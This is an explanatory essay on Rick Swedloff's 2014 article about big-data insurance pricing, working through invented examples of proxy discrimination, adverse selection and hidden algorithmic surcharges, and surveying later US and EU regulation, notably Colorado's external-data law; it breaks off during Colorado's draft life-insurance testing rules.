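# Rick Swedloff's "Risk Classification's Big Data (R)evolution": data-driven insurance pricing and its regulation

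## What did Swedloff say big data would change about insurance pricing?

Rick Swedloff's *Risk Classification's Big Data (R)evolution* (*Connecticut Insurance Law Journal*, vol. 21, 2014, pp. 339–373) is an article in American insurance law about companies that set prices by letting algorithms search large, mixed collections of data. It concerns risk classification, which means sorting insurance customers into groups by expected loss and charging each group accordingly. Swedloff is a law professor at Rutgers who litigated insurance cases in Philadelphia before he began teaching, according to his Rutgers Law School faculty page, *Rick Swedloff*.

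Swedloff wrote the article for a symposium on big data and insurance at the University of Connecticut School of Law on 3 April 2014. The keynote speaker, Connecticut's attorney general George Jepsen, talked mostly about privacy and stolen records. In the first year of a new reporting law, his office had received 427 reports of security breaches involving nearly 588,000 residents. Swedloff wrote about privacy too, but much of his paper is about the prices insurers charge, which can harm people even when no data is stolen or leaked.

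Swedloff argued that pricing with big data is a natural evolutionary step for insurers and a potentially revolutionary one for their regulators. Insurers have always looked for facts about customers that correlate with losses, and big data helps them find more. Regulators face a less familiar problem, because an algorithm can raise prices for a protected group without anyone at the company intending it or noticing. Swedloff hedged the claim about regulators, writing in the introduction that the costs "may require a revolutionary approach" and asking in the conclusion for a "somewhat revolutionary" one. He focused on pricing and set aside insurers' possible use of the same tools to find likely buyers or catch fraudulent claims.

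### How an insurer sets a price

To price a policy, an insurer groups customers with similar known characteristics and estimates the chance that one of them will suffer a loss during the policy period and the size of that loss. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss.

expected loss = chance of a loss × size of the loss

In an invented example, each driver in a group has a 2 percent chance of a $10,000 accident in a given year. Each driver's expected loss is $200, and the insurer charges that plus an amount for expenses and profit. Drivers with an 8 percent chance of the same accident have an expected loss of $800.

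Nobody can observe those percentages directly, so insurers infer them from two kinds of evidence. Feature rating uses the customer's traits, such as age and sex, or precautions, such as a smoke detector or a driving course. In Swedloff's example, a 22-year-old man pays more for car insurance than a woman of the same age because insurers believe from their claims data that young men crash more often and do more damage. Experience rating uses the customer's own record of past losses.

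If the insurer has equal numbers of the two kinds of driver and cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone $500 before expenses. The usual arguments for risk classification are all objections to this uniform price.

One concerns adverse selection, in which low-risk people tend to leave and high-risk people tend to stay when everyone pays the same price. The safer drivers pay $300 more than their expected loss, and some of them may go without cover. As they leave, the average loss among the remaining customers rises toward $800, and so does the price. Separate prices would bring the safer drivers back. Swedloff acknowledged that it is uncertain how often this happens in real markets. Some evidence suggests that cautious people both take more care and buy more insurance, in which case many low-risk people stay.

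Another argument is based on actuarial fairness, the view that each person's premium should match their expected loss. On that view, the extra $300 is a subsidy that the safer drivers never agreed to give. The last argument is about moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else bears the loss. If risky conduct raises premiums, customers have a reason to avoid it.

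In his abstract, Swedloff lists the control of moral hazard among the things insurers hope to gain from big data, but in the body of the article he withdraws most of that claim. A price can improve behavior only if the customer knows what raised it and can change that thing, and only if the change makes a loss less likely. Drivers with telematics (devices or apps that report how, when and how far a person drives) can learn to brake more gently. A person who pays more because of a pattern in her web searches probably does not know it, and searching differently would not prevent an accident. By his own reasoning, then, insurers can justify the new methods only as a way to limit adverse selection and to be fair to low-risk customers, except where the data record the dangerous conduct itself.

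Swedloff also saw drawbacks in efficiency, fairness and privacy. The fairness objection starts from risk spreading, the view of insurance as social solidarity, in which low-risk customers help pay for high-risk ones. On this view, the same $300 is the purpose of the arrangement, and every finer division of customers is a loss. People may also pay for risks they did nothing to deserve. Victims of domestic violence, for instance, tend to need more health care over their lives, and a premium that reflects this charges them for what someone else did. Privacy is a concern because insurers may want to know about HIV status, credit or drinking, and an applicant who needs a car or a house can hardly refuse to answer.

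All of these costs arise whenever insurers refine their classes, whether or not they use computers. Swedloff had to define big data before he could say what it adds.

### A definition by method

Swedloff used "big data" to mean running complex algorithms over messy and diverse data to find correlations, whatever the size of the data. Consultants at McKinsey had defined it as data sets too large for ordinary database software, but Swedloff thought definitions of this kind came largely from people with something to sell. Drawing on the researchers danah boyd and Kate Crawford, he also argued that size is a poor test. A data set that once needed a supercomputer now fits on a desktop machine, and all the Twitter messages on one topic count as big data while a census, which takes up far more room, does not.

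Big data would change how insurers find rating factors. A traditional underwriter starts with a hunch, such as that young men drive rashly, and tests it against claims records. This method finds only factors that somebody thought to test, and each usually comes with an explanation of why it matters. An algorithm can search phone records, social media posts, health records and readings from sensors in cars and clothing for any combination of facts that correlates with claims. Swedloff imagined insurers checking whether people who use their phones at certain hours, or post revealing pictures, make more liability claims or die younger. An algorithm could find such a link even if nobody had suspected it, and possibly nobody could explain it.

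In practice the distinction is less clear. An actuary can put a hundred purchased variables into a conventional regression and keep the few that are predictive, which is effectively a search. This complicates any count of how many insurers now use big data.

### Good data, by assumption

Swedloff reviewed several known defects of big data. Not everyone uses Twitter or Facebook, and some users post far more than others. Errors and gaps multiply when companies combine data sets, and cleaning the data involves subjective choices about what to count. A search through enough variables can also turn up a correlation by luck (overfitting). Swedloff put these problems aside and assumed that insurers use only data with "few biases in place, and no major errors", drawn from a good sample, and that the correlations reflect real differences in risk.

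Perez and Kloese (2026), two actuaries at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state insurance regulators work together, demonstrated the danger of overfitting in *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?*. They invented a car insurance data set of one million rows and added 100 columns of random yes-or-no answers. They kept the three columns with the strongest apparent link to losses and labeled them as buying a Fender guitar, paying for an actuarial seminar and buying Coldplay tickets. Because the answers were random, none of the three had any real connection to accidents. The guitar column failed every statistical test in the finished model, but the seminar and ticket columns passed, and the mock rate filing included a surcharge for people who bought Coldplay tickets. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about five in every hundred random columns will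 pass by chance.

Swedloff's assumption that insurers will find meaningful correlations makes his case harder to dismiss. If prices can be unfair even when the data are excellent, insurers cannot answer him by promising better data. But the assumption also leaves out the cases where insurers' prices are hardest to defend. The argument that low-risk people deserve low prices depends on the people who pay more being riskier, and they aren't if the correlation is a fluke. Swedloff was confident because private companies have every incentive to find meaningful correlations. That seems right for mistakes that lose the company money, but it is less reassuring for mistakes that overcharge customers who never shop around.

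### Spending that only moves customers about

On efficiency, Swedloff says that whether society benefits from insurers' spending on finer classification depends on who ends up with cover. Society benefits if better pricing draws in low-risk people who had no insurance, but if it only moves low-risk customers from one company to another, the spending is a waste for society, even when a single company profits from it.

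An invented example shows how sensible firms could reach that outcome. Two insurers share a market, and each can spend $5 million on big data pricing. If only one does, it wins low-risk customers from the other who are worth $8 million in profit.

| | Rival does not spend | Rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer does not spend | $0 | loses $8 million |
| Insurer spends | gains $3 million | loses $5 million |

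Each insurer is better off spending whatever its rival does, so both spend, their efforts cancel out, and each ends up $5 million poorer. Nobody new has bought insurance, and society has lost $10 million. Swedloff described the same problem without the figures, saying that companies keep investing so that a competitor with better data does not undercut them and leave them with the worse risks. He added that excited press coverage might lead executives to spend more than the new system earns.

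Swedloff called whether such waste occurs an empirical question. The answer depends on whether the investment is profitable, whether it adds new customers and whether fear of rivals is driving it. The worry seems strongest in car insurance, where most drivers must already have cover and there are few new customers to attract. Even there, telematics could be worth its cost if it made people drive better. Swedloff doubted that regulators had a role in fixing this kind of waste and left it to the industry.

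Swedloff was more inclined to see a role for them in reducing a second inefficiency, which affects customers. People may avoid learning things about themselves that an insurer could later use. His example is genetic testing. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 restricts health insurers, but it does not stop companies that sell life, disability or long-term care insurance from using test results to set prices or refuse cover. Someone who fears a higher premium may skip a test that would have helped her plan her care, and researchers lose what the result might have taught them about the disease.

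### How far insurers have gone

In 2014 Swedloff wrote that insurers had been "slow to adopt big data analytics", citing a talk by a Boston Consulting Group consultant at the symposium. That is out of date for insurers' business as a whole, but adoption in pricing is more mixed. State regulators surveyed mostly large insurers, one line of business at a time, between 2021 and early 2025. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, broke the answers down by function. The overall figure for health comes from a memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*.

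| Line | Survey year | Companies | Use, plan or explore AI for anything | Use, plan or explore AI for pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 40% |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 46% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | 40% |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 92% | 63% (with plan design) |

Only the last column bears on Swedloff's claim, and it overstates actual use because it includes companies that were merely planning or experimenting. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC: 70% of homeowner insurers are using AI, or are interested* reported that 35 percent of home insurers used AI for rating, compared with 54 percent for claims. The gap is wider in health insurance. Humphreys reported 37 percent "in production" for pricing and plan design combined, but no company had an AI model in production to calculate rating factors. Presumably the models in production help design plans or do other work short of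 setting the rate.

Insurers that price with machine learning use it to score risks and to work out how much each trait should raise or lower a premium, according to the NAIC's April 2026 overview, *Artificial Intelligence*. Car and home insurers mostly build these models themselves. In testimony to New York legislators, the NAIC (2025) also listed telematics and retention modeling among the uses in underwriting and pricing. Retention modeling predicts which customers will stay, not how likely they are to have an accident.

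Outside consumer data, which Swedloff had most in mind, seem to play a small part in health insurance pricing. Humphreys counted at most four companies in any health market that were using, planning or exploring AI to price on social circumstances, and at most three that named other factors such as biometrics or wearable devices. Cole and colleagues report that about 16 percent of home insurers told regulators they used outside data, scores or models under contracts that limit what a regulator can see when reviewing a rate filing.

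These figures are hard to compare across lines of insurance. The car survey is now five years old. The life and health surveys also counted generalized linear models, the regression formulas that actuaries have long used, as machine learning, while the car and home surveys did not. A newer draft questionnaire in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) papers asks insurers how many models they use in ratemaking, with separate columns for generalized linear models, generative and agentic systems, and all other machine learning. Twelve states were still testing the questionnaire at the end of August 2026.

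## Is it unfair to charge a group more when nobody can see who pays?

Swedloff thought that insurers using big data might not know whose premiums their models raise, and that this ignorance would change the moral argument about prices. He compared four ways a price can burden a suspect or vulnerable group. Such a group shares a trait such as race, religion, poverty or having suffered domestic violence, and society may want to shield its members from higher prices.

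### Four routes to a higher price

In the simplest case, the insurer bases the price on the trait itself. It can argue that low-risk customers might otherwise leave, and that it is fair to charge them only for their own expected losses. The argument that the price encourages care is rarely available, because customers usually can't change a trait such as sex to lower their premiums.

Swedloff raises three objections to such a price. The first is that it burdens the group unfairly, and some members may no longer be able to afford cover. The other two depend on people knowing about the price. If the public learns that victims of domestic violence pay more for health insurance, some people may decide that the victims are to blame for their medical bills. The price then reinforces a stereotype and causes a dignitary harm, the injury of being publicly marked as inferior or blameworthy, apart from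 any money lost.

An insurer can reach a similar result through a proxy, a permitted fact (or set of facts) that correlates with a trait it may not or should not use. Swedloff's example is a home insurer that charges more where crime is high. If people of color mostly live in those areas, they pay more, and all three objections apply. The argument about care is a little stronger here, but only if customers can reduce the risk, and many cannot afford to move. In *The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance* (2020), Swedloff returned to this example and suggested that higher rates might encourage efforts such as community policing. He also noted that home insurance lowers the cost of a mortgage by protecting the lender's collateral.

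Big data gives insurers proxies for group membership that no underwriter would have put on an application form. For example, Jews may search more often for the exact time of sundown, and victims of domestic violence for information about restraining orders. If an insurer admitted to charging more for such searches, anyone could tell which group was being charged more, so the stereotyping and harm to dignity would remain. But the argument that higher premiums encourage people to take care would no longer apply, since searching less doesn't make anyone healthier.

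Swedloff thought a fourth case was far more likely, in which the algorithm raises some people's prices and nobody recognizes the pattern. Either the insurer keeps its method secret, or it reveals factors that mean nothing to anyone. He imagined that people who buy a certain kind of paper towel, or call certain area codes at certain times of day, might be both riskier and more likely to belong to a vulnerable group.

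In the table, "yes" means that someone can reasonably make the argument, not that it wins.

| Basis of the price | For: limits adverse selection, fair to low risks | For: encourages care | Against: stereotyping and dignitary harm | Against: unfair burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect trait itself | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary proxy (local crime rates) | Yes | Only if the customer can control the factor | Yes | Yes |
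| Obvious big-data proxy (sundown searches) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Big-data proxy that nobody recognizes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, the unfair burden is the only objection left. Swedloff concluded that the dispute then depends on whether insurance exists to price risk or to spread it.

### How paper towels can stand in for a barred trait

In 2014 Swedloff mostly imagined single habits that would reveal a person's group, but by 2020 was more worried that several variables would together act as a proxy when none did alone.

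Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 people. Of these, 800 each have an expected loss of $500 a year. The other 200 all belong to a protected group and each have an expected loss of $900 a year. The insurer is not allowed to ask who belongs to the group. If it charges everyone the same, the price is $580 a year before expenses.

Now suppose the insurer checks each customer for a dozen ordinary traits, each found in 70 percent of the protected group and 30 percent of everyone else. A single trait, such as buying a certain brand of paper towel, reveals little, because only 140 of the 380 people who have it belong to the group. But if the traits vary independently within each group, about 85 percent of the people with seven or more of them are members. Picking out those people would catch 88 percent of the group and 4 percent of everyone else. Real habits are correlated, so an algorithm would need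 more than twelve, but it may have thousands to choose from.

Suppose the proxy flags 90 percent of the 200 people in the protected group and 5 percent of the 800 people outside it. The flagged class then contains 180 members of the protected group and 40 other people.

flagged price = (180 × $900 + 40 × $500) ÷ 220 ≈ $827

unflagged price = (20 × $900 + 760 × $500) ÷ 780 ≈ $510

| Average premium | One price for all | Proxy | Trait used openly |
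|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people in the protected group | $580 | $796 | $900 |
| 800 other people | $580 | $526 | $500 |

The insurer has obeyed the ban, but the protected group still pays about $270 more on average, roughly two-thirds of the gap that would exist if the insurer used the trait openly. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the algorithm uses whatever predicts claims. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes such models as effectively reconstructing the forbidden trait from neutral features.

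Banning proxies one at a time does not help much. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, points out that if the law barred a bank from using zip codes, its algorithm would find other traits that correlate with race, perhaps slightly less well. If the law barred those too, the algorithm would find others.

### The 40 people in the wrong class

The 40 low-risk people in the flagged class pay $827 to insure a $500 risk. Swedloff saw that a system can work well overall and still misclassify some people, and that if the system is opaque, they can't find out why or fix the error. All insurers make such errors, but a customer who is wrongly recorded as having no smoke detector can correct the error by sending in a photograph of it.

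The insurer would also have trouble noticing the problem. It collects about $182,000 from the flagged class and expects to pay out the same amount in claims, so comparing premiums with losses would reveal nothing wrong. The 20 high-risk people who pay $510 because the insurer didn't flag them have no reason to complain.

Opening the files would be of limited help, because the facts about the 40 are correct and they do buy the paper towels. The best evidence that they are cheap to insure is that they don't belong to the protected group, which the insurer isn't allowed to consider. They have a grievance on either view of insurance, because they pay $327 more than their own expected loss and $247 more than they would if everyone shared the cost equally.

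### Pricing risk or spreading it

People who believe in actuarial fairness think the 200 should pay more because they cost more to insure, and object to the proxy only because it is imprecise. Those who believe in risk spreading think $580 was the right price all along. Swedloff is right that secrecy exposes this disagreement, but the choice is less stark than he suggests.

An insurer can also charge something between fully separate prices and a uniform price. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) puts these options on a scale from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (uniform), and the decision-maker picks a point on it. In the invented pool, a regulator who wanted to halve the $400 gap could have the insurer charge $540 and $740, which brings in the same total. To do this, the insurer would have to know who belonged to the group or have a very good proxy.

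Risk spreading alone also doesn't explain why suspect groups deserve special protection, because it counts against charging anybody more, including careless drivers. Singling out some groups for protection requires a further reason. Swedloff gives one when he discusses crime: a neighborhood's risk may have historical and sociological causes for which society as a whole bears some responsibility. Someone who is otherwise happy with actuarial pricing could accept that reason.

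That further reason also affects how seriously to take a hidden proxy. Hellman sorts accounts of what makes a fact a proxy into three kinds. On the statistical account, which she takes from Prince and Schwarcz's *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), a fact is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the trait. On the historical account, it is a proxy if past discrimination explains the connection. In American constitutional law, it is a proxy only if somebody chose it because of its connection with the trait. The dozen facts in the invented pool are a proxy in the statistical sense, since they predict losses only by picking out the group, but not in the constitutional sense, because nobody chose them for that purpose.

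Hellman argues that ordinary usage cannot settle which account is correct. In the sense that matters, calling something a proxy means that we should treat it as if it were the protected trait, and whether we should depends on why that trait is protected. Her approach suggests two different readings of Swedloff's fourth case. A proxy that nobody can see is a much smaller wrong if the law protects race because open racial pricing demeans people. But if the law protects race because higher prices add to existing disadvantages, the hidden proxy does the same kind of damage as open racial pricing.

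A group can also pay more when there is no proxy. Suppose one group drives farther to work and is charged more for it, and mileage fully explains the difference in its claims. Mileage is not a proxy for membership here, because knowing who belongs to the group would not improve the prediction. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) shows formally that even when the protected trait is irrelevant to the best estimate, the resulting price can fail all three of the standard tests of equality between groups that the paper considers. So a regulator who removes every proxy may still not have met Swedloff's objection, which is about who pays.

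*Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) works out how far an insurer can relieve a group while still charging everybody exactly what their risk warrants. It measures how much the mix of protected groups differs from one price class to another. An insurer can make its classes more alike up to a certain point, but past that point some premiums must move away from individual risk. In the invented pool, group membership and expected loss coincide, so any class that mixes the two kinds of customer misprices someone. At $580, the 800 each pay $80 too much and the 200 each pay $320 too little. Most real groups overlap far more in their risks, so the insurer has some room to make its classes less revealing of group membership without mispricing anyone.

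### Vampire novels

Swedloff objected separately to correlations that burden no recognizable group but have no plausible causal explanation. He imagined an insurer discovering that people who buy vampire novels, "like" vampire films on Facebook or follow vampire authors on Twitter take more risks. Customers could give up the novels, but there is no reason to think they would then have fewer accidents, so it seems arbitrary to charge them more for their taste in books.

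The reply is that somebody has to pay for the losses. Suppose 100 fans have an expected loss of $700 each and 900 other people have one of $500. If a regulator bans the factor, everyone pays $520. Each fan saves $180, and each of the others pays $20 more to cover people who really are riskier. Swedloff took this reply seriously but asked why the others should enjoy a low price when they have done nothing to earn it. If no one can explain why the fans are high risks, no one can explain why the rest are low risks either, and the question is again whether to charge people according to their risk or spread the losses across everyone.

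Swedloff's examples mix coincidences with real correlations that aren't causal. He compares factors such as reading vampire novels to the near-perfect correlation between cheese consumption in the United States and deaths by entanglement in bedsheets. That correlation is a coincidence, like the one behind the surcharge for Coldplay tickets in the mock rate filing, and he had already ruled out coincidences by assumption. Reading vampire novels could really correlate with risk without causing it, if a taste for thrills leads people both to the books and to fast driving. A coincidence should not affect prices under any theory of insurance, but a real correlation with a hidden common cause is a harder case.

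Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, distinguish classes that do not match real risk at all, classes that match it through a factor known not to be causal, and classes that people take to be causal but still find unacceptable, such as genetic risk in health insurance. They add that the last two are very hard to tell apart, because what counts as a cause depends partly on what people at the time are ready to believe.

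The reason a trait predicts insurance losses can be disputed or misunderstood. When American plaintiffs challenged pricing by sex in the 1980s, they argued that women had cheaper car claims because they drove less. Insurers have defended credit scores as a sign of careful behavior, but critics showed that the scores predicted whether people would file a claim after an accident, not whether they would have an accident. The most troubling example is Frederick Hoffman's 1896 book on the higher mortality of black Americans, which the insurer Prudential backed. Hoffman took the correlation as proof of an innate racial cause, where others would have looked to living conditions.

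Hoffman gave a causal explanation for his classification, and it made the classification worse. Requiring such explanations would stop insurers from basing prices on vampire novels, but it would also reward whichever insurer had the most persuasive account of its data. Swedloff came to doubt that algorithms could meet this requirement, writing in 2020 that an explanation fabricated from thousands of characteristics would be "at best, a post hoc rationalization".

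Requiring a rating factor to cause losses makes most sense when the insurer wants to change behavior. The American Academy of Actuaries, in *An Actuarial View of Correlation and Causation* (2022), defines causality as a relation in which a change in one variable brings about a change in the other. A higher premium can prevent accidents only if the behavior it discourages has that relation to accidents. A stable correlation is enough when the insurer only wants to predict losses.

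### When the secret comes out

The "no" in the bottom row of the table depends on nobody finding out who pays more, but Swedloff's own remedy would help people find out. In 2014 he wanted regulators to find out whether, for example, African Americans were paying more for a particular kind of cover. In 2020 he went further and proposed that regulators let insurers gather data on prices and race and then publish them, so that researchers could look for groups that pay more. Once the figures are public, anyone can read that a certain group pays $270 more on average, so ignorance no longer protects the group from stigma.

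Fairly ordinary statistics can find the pattern, provided that someone has data on the protected trait. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes two methods. The first is to put the trait back into the pricing formula and see how the effects of the other factors change. In the invented pool, flagged people pay $317 more than unflagged people, but the effect of the flag drops to zero once group membership is in the formula, which shows that the flag was standing in for group membership. The second method is to try to predict the trait from the permitted facts. This gives weaker evidence because it shows only that a proxy could be at work, not how much it affects prices.

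Even without data on individual policyholders, outsiders can sometimes find signs that a group pays more. A 2017 analysis by Larson and colleagues, cited by Barry and Charpentier, found that car liability premiums averaged 10 percent higher in American zip codes associated with minority populations.

Publishing the gap need not do the same harm as an openly racial price. Readers might blame the insurer rather than the group, especially if the regulator publishes the gap in order to close it. But Swedloff expressly allows a state to decide that a line of insurance is about pricing risk and to let the gap stand. Officials will then have looked at the figures and announced that the group should keep paying more, which seems at least as likely to stigmatize people as a surcharge on sundown searches. Swedloff's fourth case therefore describes prices before anyone has investigated them, and a regulator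 who follows his advice cannot count on the "no" in that column.

This doesn't make secrecy the better policy. It spares the group some stigma but leaves the burden in place, and it leaves the 40 misclassified people with nobody to complain to.

### Prices that drivers can respond to

The table also lists big-data proxies as not encouraging care, which is too sweeping. In a late footnote, Swedloff allows an exception for risky conduct that customers can see and control, and telematics can qualify. Swedloff noted in 2020 that the car insurer Metromile charged by the mile, using a device plugged into the customer's car. Customers who pay this way know that each mile costs them money, can often drive less, and have fewer chances to crash if they do.

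The exception matters for Swedloff's main argument because a factor can be visible while its connection to a group is not. He treats a factor that the insurer discloses, but that nobody links to a group, like a secret one. That works for paper towels but not for driving at night. Suppose an insurer openly charges more for trips after midnight. The price may prevent a crash by persuading a student to go home earlier, but a hospital cleaner on the night shift has no such choice and has to pay it. If night workers came disproportionately from a protected group, the insurer could truthfully say that its price encouraged care, while nobody noticed that the group was paying more. Swedloff's table has no row for that combination.

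## What did he ask regulators to do, and have they done it?

Swedloff wanted regulators to protect customers' privacy as well as deal with unequal prices. Some states protect private facts by barring insurers from asking about them. These bans were more effective when insurers relied mainly on application forms and found it expensive to investigate further. In his *Connecticut Insurance Law Journal* article, Swedloff described two ways insurers can get around them. They can look up a fact, for instance by reading what an applicant has told his friends on Facebook about his sexual orientation, or predict it from other data, for instance by using a customer's purchases to predict a pregnancy.

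Swedloff argued that insurers should not be allowed to look up or infer information they may not ask for. He left open which information deserves this protection.

The rule is simple to apply to an insurer that gives each applicant a pregnancy score. But suppose a disability insurer's algorithm charges more to people who buy certain vitamins and lotions, most of whom are pregnant. The algorithm never predicts pregnancy as a separate step, so an auditor looking for that step would not find one. To see the pattern, the auditor would have to compare pregnant customers' prices with everyone else's, which requires someone to know who is pregnant, the same information the rule protects.

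In 2014 Swedloff stated as fact that the retailer Target had predicted which customers were pregnant and passed the results to its marketing department. In 2020 he called the story "apocryphal" and wrote that it "was proven false". He cited an essay by Colin Fraser, but in the title Fraser denies a narrower claim, that Target worked out a teenager's pregnancy before her father did. The correction doesn't defeat the privacy argument, which requires only that such predictions be possible, but it removes the argument's best-known real example.

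### The 2014 proposals

Insurance law mostly controls which facts insurers use to set prices. Swedloff wanted regulators to look at the resulting prices. They would first find out whether particular groups pay more. This would also mean extra work for insurers, who would have to search their own prices for patterns. He did not limit the search to groups the law usually protects, and gave people without children as another example.

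Legislators and regulators would then decide how far each line of insurance should spread risk. Swedloff thought the case for spreading was stronger in home insurance, because home ownership matters so much and buyers can hardly avoid the insurance. If a state chose to spread risk, legislators "should prohibit carriers from placing any extra burden on suspect classes". Otherwise, the state could ignore disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face burdens one group more heavily, whether or not anyone intended it.

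Swedloff's ban on "any extra burden" is stricter than American disparate-impact law usually is. A company can normally defend a neutral rule by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose and that no less discriminatory rule would achieve it. In the invented pool of 1,000 customers, with the hidden proxy, the protected group paid $796 on average and everyone else paid $526. Under Swedloff's ban, both averages would have to be $580. Under the usual test, the insurer could keep the gap if it showed that no less discriminatory method predicted losses as well. Swedloff treated the two standards as one, but they lead to opposite results in the case that worried him most, where the correlation with losses is real.

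Legislators would have to change the law before regulators could impose the stricter standard, because most states already prohibit "unfairly discriminatory" rates in a different sense. Swedloff explained in 2020 that the phrase means prices that don't match differences in expected losses and costs. A uniform $580 price could break such a law, because low-risk customers would be subsidizing high-risk ones.

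To protect privacy, Swedloff proposed audits of insurers' data sets, source code and programmers' notes. Auditors would check whether companies had removed personal details from the data used to build their models, whether they were collecting data they shouldn't, and whether the models made improper predictions. He also suggested hearings for people who believe an insurer has gathered or used inappropriate data. A hearing could help someone whose private details were in a database, but not the 40 low-risk people the proxy misclassified, because the facts about them are accurate and may be ordinary.

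All of this would require regulators with the technical skill to analyze data, algorithms and prices. It would also require political will, which Swedloff doubted existed. He pointed out in a footnote that most states had not even prohibited insurers from openly using race, religion or national origin.

### What he changed in 2020

In January 2019 New York's Department of Financial Services told life insurers that used algorithms not to include race, domestic violence and other protected traits in their pricing, and to explain why some customers paid more. Swedloff wrote in a 2020 essay for ProMarket, a blog at the University of Chicago's business school, that such rules "miss the mark".

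He objected to both halves of the letter. Banning a variable does little when an algorithm can infer it from others, and neither does requiring an explanation if the price depends on thousands of facts that nobody chose for a reason.

The first objection is stronger than the second. Swedloff concedes in the essay that people can find out which characteristics an algorithm uses, and denies only that anyone can give a causal explanation for all of them. But a customer may not need one. If an insurer tells her that a recorded court judgment added $90 to her premium, she can check whether the judgment is really hers, even if nobody knows why people with judgments die younger. New York's approach also suits insurers that still price with conventional formulas and a short list of factors. There were many of them in 2020, and there still are.

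Swedloff kept his proposal to examine disparate impact but dropped the flat rule against extra burdens. He now wrote that whether a gap matters depends on the line of insurance, its social importance and "the potential causal story". He found it defensible to charge older people more for life insurance because they are more likely to die soon and have had longer to save. He thought it unreasonable to make young women alone pay for childbirth through health insurance, since men are also involved and society values children. These distinctions are sensible, but they rely on causal explanations, which he had just argued algorithms could not supply.

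The 2014 plan did not explain where regulators would get data on race. Swedloff later called for letting insurers collect it and for publishing the results.

Two further problems were new, and the first was pricing by willingness to pay. For example, two drivers might pose the same risk and have both been with their insurer for ten years, but one has never complained about the price while the other shops around and threatens to leave. The insurer may charge the first driver more, up to 30 percent more according to a National Public Radio report that Swedloff cited.

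Neither view of insurance justifies the extra $300. It doesn't reflect risk, and it doesn't help anyone at higher risk, because the insurer keeps it. Yet Swedloff was cautious about a ban, because hotels and airlines do the same thing and customers in a competitive market should switch to another insurer. Many don't switch, and in a Consumer Reports survey, only 9 percent of homeowners had changed insurers in the previous three years. He concluded that there might be a case for prohibiting the practice. By May 2016, 18 states and Washington, D.C., had already limited or banned it.

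The other new problem was who owns the data from telematics devices. A careful driver may want to use her record to get a lower price from a competitor. If her insurer owns the record, she can't prove that she is careful, and the insurer can overcharge her. Swedloff raised the same worry about John Hancock, a life insurer that tracks customers through wearable devices.

A dangerous driver would instead want the right to stop the old insurer from passing the record on, but that right might not help much. Swedloff noted that insurers could assume the worst about any applicant without a record, because they can't tell a bad driver from someone who never had a device. Once careful drivers can show their records, everyone else has to show theirs or pay a dangerous driver's premium.

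### What the law checks now

Lawmakers and regulators have since taken up parts of his program. The table groups rules by whether they cover outcomes (the prices people pay), inputs (the data and variables), or a company's own procedures.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2021 statute | Outcomes | No testing rules as of June 2026 |
| Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 | Company procedures | In force for life, car and health insurance |
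| New York's 2024 circular letter | Inputs and outcomes, which insurers test themselves | Guidance |
| NAIC model bulletin (2023) | Company procedures | Takes effect state by state |
| NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool | Inputs and company procedures | Twelve states testing it in August 2026 |
| Federal housing rule | Outcomes in home insurance | Housing department proposed repeal in January 2026 |
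| Affordable Care Act | Inputs | In force for health insurance |
| EU AI Act | Inputs and company procedures | Duties start in December 2027 for life and health pricing |

### Colorado's missing test

Colorado came closest to what Swedloff wanted. Its House voted 41 to 23 for a bill limiting how insurers use outside data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), and the governor signed it in July 2021. The statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), covers outside data such as credit scores, shopping habits and social media, along with algorithms that use them. Insurers may not use these in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, religion, sex, disability or several other traits, and no one has to prove intent.

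Under the definition, using data is unfair discrimination only if the data correlates with a protected trait and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for the group that exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. In the invented pool, the protected group pays $270 more on average but costs $400 more to insure. The insurer could argue that this gap is lawful because it is smaller than the difference in losses. A loyalty surcharge that fell mostly on one race would be much harder to defend, because losses could not explain it.

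Colorado therefore seems to have combined Swedloff's method with the view of insurance he favored less. Regulators are supposed to look at outcomes, but a group has a complaint only if it pays more than its risk can justify. The commissioner must write separate testing rules for each type of insurance, which resembles Swedloff's line-by-line approach. But the same definition of unfair discrimination applies to every line, so the commissioner can decide how to test each one but can't decide whether its risk should be spread.

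In 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance drafted a test for life insurers in its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and locations. They would then compare approval rates and premiums per $1,000 of cover across racial groups, and could adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, policy type and policy size. A statistically significant gap would lead to further testing if a group's approval rate differed from white applicants' by at least five percentage points, or if its premium was at least 5 percent above the average for all policies.

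The protected group in the invented pool pays 37 percent more than the average, so the insurer would have to go on to the last stage and fit two regressions, one with estimated race and one without. If adding race changed the effect of any outside-data variable at all, the insurer would have to treat that variable as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

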